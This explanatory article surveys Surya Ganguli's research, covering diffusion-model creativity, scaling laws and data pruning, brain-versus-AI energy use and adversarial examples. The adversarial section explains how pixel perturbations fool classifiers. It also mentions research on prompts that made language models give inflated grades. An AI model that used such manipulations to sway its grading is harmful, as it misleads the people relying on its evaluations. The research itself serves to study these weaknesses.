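Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional spiral, sequences of zeros and ones, handwritten digits, small colour photographs and pictures of tree bark. The models could also remove noise from images and fill in missing parts. These tests showed that the idea worked, but the images were well below the standard people now expect from image generators.

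Other researchers made the method practical. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon published a closely related method, which estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel generated high-quality images by using a better network and training it to predict the added noise. Ganguli said in an interview with Weiler in *Neuroscience and AI* that diffusion models "sort of came out of my lab". That fairly describes the original idea, but the later work contributed at least as much to the products people use.

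The success of these models raised a theoretical puzzle, which Mason Kamb, a graduate student at Stanford, took up with Ganguli. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, began by asking what a perfectly trained model would do. At each step, a diffusion model changes a noisy image *x* in the direction that makes it more probable, which researchers call the score. For a finite set of training images *x*ᵢ, the exact score is

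score(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*x*) (√ᾱ *x*ᵢ − *x*) / (1 − ᾱ),

where ᾱ measures how much of the original signal is left and *w*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that *x* started out as training image *i*. Each training image in effect pulls on *x*, and the likelier origins pull harder. If *x* moves slightly closer to one training image, that image's pull gets stronger, which brings *x* closer still. The process ends with an exact copy. A perfectly trained model could therefore only reproduce its training images, and anything original must come from a failure to learn the exact score.

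Kamb and Ganguli traced this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the image. The first is locality, which means that the change to each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is equivariance, which means that if the input image shifts, the output shifts with it, so a patch gets the same treatment wherever it lies.

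They then derived the best score that a network with these properties could have. The formula is similar, but it compares the patch around each pixel with all the patches in the training set, instead of comparing whole images. Distant parts of the picture can then be based on different training images, producing a mosaic of patches. Locality makes these mosaics possible, because equivariance alone would produce only shifted copies of the training images. Equivariance allows patches to appear outside their original positions.

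If the training set is just two images, one all black and one all white, a perfect model can produce only those two. But a model that looks at patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel matches the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such images grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their equations and a trained network the same initial noise and compared the resulting images. They took only the patch size at each stage from the trained networks. The table gives the median *r*², which measures how much of the variation in the network's image the theory accounts for. A perfect match would score 1.

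| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

ResNet and UNet are two common designs of convolutional network. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for the best network, 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on FashionMNIST. The UNet's figure for faces comes from the version of the theory without equivariance. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout that dataset, and a UNet can use the whole image to locate each pixel.

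The equations predict individual images remarkably well, but some accounts exaggerated their accuracy. Stanford Electrical Engineering reposted a claim that the equations could "identically match" the networks' outputs with 90% accuracy. An *r*² of 0.9 means that the predicted and actual images are very similar, not that nine out of ten are identical.

The theory also explains why image generators make familiar mistakes such as drawing trousers with three legs. In the last stages, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. The trained networks sometimes drew such trousers, and the equations produced the same mistakes.

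The theory fits less well when a network includes attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. For a UNet with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median *r*² fell to 0.77, though a model that only memorised would have scored 0.48. The network often turned the predicted patchwork into a recognisable object, and the theory doesn't explain how. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025) described image generators' creativity as possibly "an inevitable by-product of their architecture". The evidence for this comes from small convolutional networks, while leading image generators use attention, respond to text and produce much larger pictures.

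Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. A rival paper, *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, attributes it to the images, in which nearby pixels tend to be related, rather than to the convolutional design. If this is right, networks of other designs should behave locally too. Newer work, such as *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), continues the debate.

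### Learning from more data

Kamb and Ganguli's theory takes the training data as given. Another part of Ganguli's research asks how much a network gains from having more. In a typical scaling law, the loss falls as a power of the number of training examples, *P*:

*L* ∝ *P*^(−ν).

For one large language model, ν was 0.095, so ten times as much data reduced the loss by only about 20%. Ganguli's explanation is that new examples chosen at random mostly repeat what is already in a large dataset.

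In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether discarding redundant examples would give better results. The team included researchers from Meta and the University of Tübingen. They began with a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, that learns to divide random points into two classes. The closer a point is to the boundary between the classes, the harder it is to classify.

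Ganguli and his colleagues used statistical mechanics to calculate the error after training on different subsets of the data. They found that keeping the hard examples works best when data is plentiful, because those examples show exactly where the boundary between classes lies. When data is scarce, the easy examples are more useful because the network must first learn roughly where the boundary is. Experiments with a deep network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

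For randomly chosen data, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/*P*, where *P* is the number of training examples. Keeping a fixed fraction of the examples helps at first, but the error eventually returns to this power law. If researchers keep a smaller fraction as the original dataset grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, and each new example continues to add information.

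This result requires a nearly perfect measure of difficulty. The researchers modeled an imperfect measure by tilting the boundary used to rank the examples away from the true one. With a tilt of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit, and with 20 degrees the limit rises to 46%. Below these limits, the power law returns.

In practice the gains were smaller. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best measures let Sorscher and colleagues discard about 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the ten measures they compared did poorly. One of the best, a new measure that needed no labels, sorted the images into clusters and counted an image as hard if it lay far from the centre of its cluster. All the measures tended to discard too much from some classes, so the researchers had to rebalance the data.

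Ganguli and his colleagues found that, with pruned training data, errors fell faster than a power law over the range they tested, on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. But *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argued that methods which rank examples by a score generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and therefore can't beat power-law scaling. In both papers, the main difficulty is that exponential improvement depends on heavy pruning, which needs a better measure of which examples to keep than anyone had.

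Neither paper explained why a particular language model's loss falls at the rate it does. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós and colleagues derived that rate from the statistics of the text. Cagnetta works in Trieste and Raventós at Stanford. Ganguli and Matthieu Wyart, both members of the Simons Collaboration, led the work.

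Their theory uses two measurements of a text, which a language model reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). The first is how fast the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is known. After *n* tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to *n*^(−γ). The second is how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens *n* positions apart, its strength is proportional to *n*^(−β).

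The derivation has three steps:

1. In a sample of *P* tokens, random noise in the measured links is about *P*^(−1/2). A network can detect a link over distance *n* only if *n*^(−β) is larger than this noise.
2. The longest useful distance is therefore about *P*^(1/(2β)).
3. Putting this distance into the first measurement shows that the reducible part of the loss falls as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185, so ten times as much text should remove about 35% of the reducible loss. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so the same increase should remove about 28%.

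Cagnetta and colleagues tested these predictions by training small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style language models on different amounts of text. The loss fell at close to the predicted rates on both collections. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should change with more data, and the curves for different context lengths lined up as expected after rescaling. The agreement is more convincing because the team did not adjust the exponent to fit the learning curves. They did use trained models to estimate γ, because counting every long sequence of tokens would be impossible, but models of quite different designs gave consistent values.

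The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use any link it can detect. Experiments with short contexts supported this assumption, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks. The WikiText prediction also relies on links over roughly the first 32 tokens, and links weaken at a different rate beyond that range.

The tests covered useful distances of only a few tens of tokens. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, so researchers will have to check whether the formula holds at that scale. The formula also does not cover the effect of making a network larger. Other explanations of scaling laws remain possible. Maissam Barkeshli, another member of the Simons Collaboration, and two colleagues reported in 2026 that power laws can appear even when the training data contain no explicit power-law structure.

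## What he has said about AI

Ganguli argues that theories of how neural networks work have fallen far behind the systems companies are building. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, his 2026 *Daedalus* essay, he wrote that AI systems have "large and mysterious surfaces of both capabilities and fragilities" and that scientists understand very little about either. He wants physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers to build a common science of intelligence, partly so that engineers can make AI trustworthy, robust and "aligned with human needs".

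Ganguli was interested in AI before he worked in physics. He arrived at MIT planning to study AI, which then relied mostly on explicit symbols and rules, and asked in a lecture whether computer scientists should try to reverse-engineer the brain. The professor told him to ignore the brain because "It'll just confuse you", according to *Mind in the mirror*, a Stanford profile by Morrison.

In 2019, Ganguli discussed AI on a podcast with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In its notice for the episode, *Behind the Tech with artificial intelligence innovator Surya Ganguli* (2019), Microsoft asked whether people can guide AI "so it's good for the world". Stanford HAI's *Stanford's Surya Ganguli Joins Microsoft CTO, Kevin Scott, on His Podcast* (2019) listed more technical topics, including energy use, learning from less data, unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data that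 nobody has labelled) and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Researchers have since made great progress on unsupervised learning by training language models to predict the next word in ordinary text, but these models need so much text that the problem of learning from less data has become more obvious.

Ganguli discussed data and energy again in an October 2024 TED AI talk, *Can AI Match the Human Brain?*, and in the 2026 essay. He put a language model's training data at one trillion words in the talk and ten trillion in the essay. In the essay, he also made robustness one of his three main comparisons between brains and machines, and dropped a remark that AI could not yet do "deep logical reasoning".

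### What counts as understanding

Ganguli must mean more by understanding a network than reading its weights, which engineers can already do. He borrows a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that people understand a physical system if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For example, an engineer understands something about fluids if they can say roughly how water will move around a rock without working through the Navier–Stokes equations step by step, as a computer can.

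Ganguli proposes describing a neural network through a hierarchy of approximations. The simplest description would capture only the main features of the network's behaviour, and each level below it would add detail and accuracy. Physicists call this kind of simplification coarse-graining. Someone who understood the network could move between levels and know which parts of the circuit matter for a given behaviour. The formula he derived with Saxe and McClelland passes Feynman's test for linear networks, because researchers can use it to calculate a pattern's learning time without running the training.

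It is less certain that large language models have such a hierarchy. Coarse-graining works for a gas because the details of individual molecules average out, but a language model's answer can depend on one stored fact or one word in the prompt. His test is still useful, because a model that predicts a network's behaviour may be as hard to understand as the network itself. Ganguli has the same worry about digital twins of the brain. He told Weiler that it "keeps me up at night" to think that neuroscientists might replace a brain they don't understand with a model they don't understand.

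### How much data people need

Ganguli estimates that a language model trains on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about 100 million, a ratio of 100,000 to one. He says a person would need 240,000 years to read the model's training text, which works out to about 114,000 words a day, or seven and a half hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

The usual reply is that people also learn by seeing, touching and moving, and that evolution prepared their brains before birth. Ganguli accepts that sight and action matter, but doubts that watching more scenes and objects could explain how people got from Newton's physics to Einstein's in about ten generations. People who are blind from birth also learn language and mathematics, so learning these can't require a huge supply of images. Sight gives most people far more raw data than text does, but one moment looks much like the next,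 and Ganguli argues that repetitive data add little.

In the TED talk, Ganguli answered the point about evolution with a calculation. Everything a person inherits has to pass through DNA, which holds about 700 megabytes, or by his conversion about 600 million words. Adding the 100 million words of experience gives 700 million. Ten trillion words is still about 14,000 times that total, compared with 100,000 times the words of experience alone.

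This calculation puts a limit on how much knowledge evolution can store in a genome, but not on how useful that knowledge can be. A short program can specify a very good way of learning, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to select one. Ganguli's own research gives some support to this idea. With Agrim Gupta, Silvio Savarese and Fei-Fei Li, he let simulated robots evolve their body shapes. Later generations learned faster because their bodies were easier to control, as he explained in a February 2026 talk that appears in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026). Evolution had improved their bodies without giving them any extra training data.

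The results being compared are also very different. No person knows as much law, medicine and programming, in as many languages, as a leading language model does. But the gap is probably too large for breadth alone to explain, and Ganguli's suggestions for closing it are sensible whatever its exact size. Teachers put lessons in order, children run small experiments to test their ideas about the world, and societies keep the books most worth reading. A model in the first stage of training gets text in a mostly random order and has to predict what comes next. Ganguli wants a "science of machine teaching" to improve on this.

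### Watts and megawatts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large language model can take tens of megawatts. Ganguli describes this as a gap of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a million.

That ratio compares one person's brain with the training of a model that many people will use. If a million people use it, each user's share of the 20 megawatts is 20 watts, the same as a brain uses. The ratio is different for total energy, which also depends on time. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, and a 20-megawatt training run lasting 100 days uses 48,000, so the ratio is about 14,000 to one before dividing by the number of users.

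Running the finished model takes additional energy, but it can use less than a human brain doing the same task. Ganguli told Weiler, from memory, that making one image takes as much energy as fully charging a phone. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, enough to power a brain for 45 minutes, and many illustrators would need longer than that to produce a detailed picture.

The figures show that a system with general intelligence can run on 20 watts, which no present AI system comes close to doing, but they don't establish that AI uses a million times more energy than people for the same work.

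Ganguli blames digital computing for much of the difference. A chip represents numbers as bits and has to switch each one quickly and almost without error, which takes energy. In a brain, synapses often fail and signals take milliseconds, but the result is usually good enough. Neurons also add their inputs by letting voltages combine, while a chip needs a circuit of many transistors to add two numbers. Today's chips use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for reliable computation, so engineers could save a lot of energy without giving up digital computing.

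With Sarah Harvey and Subhaneil Lahiri, Ganguli calculated the smallest error a chemical sensor can achieve with a given amount of energy. The best possible sensors resembled G-protein-coupled receptors, which cells use to detect outside signals. In a study of fruit flies with Kevin Mann, Stephane Deny and Thomas Clandinin, he compared neural activity with levels of ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. ATP rose when neurons became active, even though activity uses it up, and stayed high long enough to power the activity that was likely to follow. The team interpreted this as a sign that the brain predicts where it will need energy.

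He also works on hardware that evolution could not have produced, which uses atoms as neurons and photons as synapses. One such system acts as a Hopfield network, a model of memory that recovers a stored pattern from a fragment. These devices suit particular calculations, and it isn't yet clear that they could replace the chips that run large language models.

### Adversarial examples

Of these gaps, Ganguli has the most direct evidence for the one in robustness. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly to people, so that a network misclassifies it. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the error. Each change is too small to see, but thousands together can turn the answer from "dog" to "cat".

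Researchers have known about adversarial examples for more than a decade but haven't solved the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offered a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The team studied the region of this space that a network assigns to a class, such as cats, with more than 90% confidence.

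They explored each region by starting from random noise and changing the image until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread across, using the participation ratio

*d* = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where each λⱼ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, *d* is 10.

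| Network | Dimensions of image space | Network's region for a class | Real photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, which matches images to text | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network's region should contain exponentially more images than people would recognise. Salvatore and colleagues call this "exponential misalignment". Most of the images they found look like noise. CLIP's region was as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

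If a region extends in nearly every direction, any image should lie close to it. For a simplified region with *d* dimensions in a space of *D*, the average squared distance from a random point is about (*D* − *d*)/6, plus a correction for the region's limited size. In the team's simulation, this average fell from about 500 to about 50 as *d* increased. But the standard attack can change each colour value by at most 8/255, which limits the squared distance to about 3. The simplified model therefore explains the trend but not why such small attacks succeed.

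The tests on real networks are stronger evidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions, roughly 25 times as many as the photographs. The paper shows detailed samples from some of the networks. The best of these withstood attacks on 71% of test images, and its classes with the fewest dimensions produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer instead of noise.

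But a region's dimension and its distance from random images are not independent measurements. The search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search barely changes the noise, so the samples keep nearly all of its dimensions. A high participation ratio is therefore partly another sign that the network is easy to fool, and the experiments don't show that lowering the ratio would make a network robust. The comparison with people is also loose, because the team measured only photographs, and people can recognise other images too, including a photograph of a cat with faint grain added to every pixel.

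Salvatore and colleagues see their work as a warning for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Image classifiers and language models both have to behave well on an enormous number of possible inputs, but a language model's task is much harder to specify. Language models also have adversarial examples. In 2024, Atsushi Yamamura and Ganguli designed prompts that made language models give higher marks when grading work.

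Ganguli hopes that brains can help with this problem. One idea is to train a network both to do a task and to imitate recordings from an animal doing the same task, in case some of the brain's robustness carries over. He described this to Weiler as a "kind of crazy direction". By February 2026, he was helping to set up a company, Metamorphic, to build digital twins of the primate brain with a Stanford project called Enigma. One of the company's aims was to use brain data to train robust AI.

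### Solving problems and understanding them

Ganguli's 2024 remark about reasoning was out of date within a year. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems with full written proofs.

His 2026 essay describes how an AI system can get better at finding proofs. A language model guesses the next step of a proof, and a program checks it. If the step is wrong, the model tries another. Training on the successful proofs improves its guesses, which helps it find more proofs. Ganguli calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks it could greatly speed up the design of drugs, materials and computers.

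He says it is possible in principle and gives the example of evolution, which led from simple chemical reactions to human intelligence. That took billions of years, so the example is weak evidence of how fast AI might improve. His method also requires a reliable way to check each result. A program can check a proof in minutes, but testing a drug in patients takes years.

Ganguli argues that if the goal is a working drug or a true theorem, people don't strictly need to understand how the AI found it. Basic science is different because its purpose is human insight. For example, a computer could confirm that a long proof about the equations of fluid flow is correct without giving anyone a better intuition for how fluids move.

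In the essay, Ganguli asks what role human understanding will have if AI can solve major problems without it. He is hopeful, and expects that the human drive to understand and create will shape how scientists use AI. He gives no reason why this drive would prevail over commercial pressure for results.

### Self-awareness in machines

Ganguli describes consciousness and the sense of self as "uniquely biological" for now. But he thinks future machines may gain a rudimentary awareness of themselves as agents in the world. He bases this on a hypothesis by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in which an animal's brain keeps one map of the outside world and another of the body's internal state. To stay alive, the animal has to predict how things outside will affect its body, such as water that could relieve its thirst or a predator that could kill it. The sense of self may come from the model that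 makes these predictions.

He proposes to test the idea with a digital twin of many brain regions. Damaging part of the twin should change its behaviour as damage to the same region changes a patient's. In some people with chronic pain, for example, damage to the cingulate cortex leaves the pain but removes the suffering that normally comes with it.

A successful test would be good evidence about how brains represent the self, but it would not settle whether the twin felt anything. On this account, even a robot that predicted how its surroundings would affect its battery and motors might have the beginnings of self-awareness, though many people would doubt that it experienced anything. Ganguli admits that scientists are "very far" from building such a twin.

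### Safety and policy

Ganguli's clearest policy proposal is more public money for academic research on intelligence. In the TED talk, he said that universities are free from "the tyranny of quarterly earnings reports" and can share what they learn. In the talk that Digital Watch published, he regretted that advances increasingly happen "behind closed doors at companies" and called it imperative to expand public investment. He has a stake in both universities and business. As an academic he stands to benefit from such funding, but he also has ties to investors and announced a company in the same talk.

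He has said less about how to make current systems safe. Talking to Weiler, he compared reinforcement learning from human feedback to parenting. In this method, people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. He said the method had been key to releasing language models to the public, but that companies hadn't "quite nailed the best way to do that yet".

In the essay, the two talks and the interview with Weiler, Ganguli takes no position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how governments should regulate it or whether companies should slow down. This omission is not evidence of his views on these questions.
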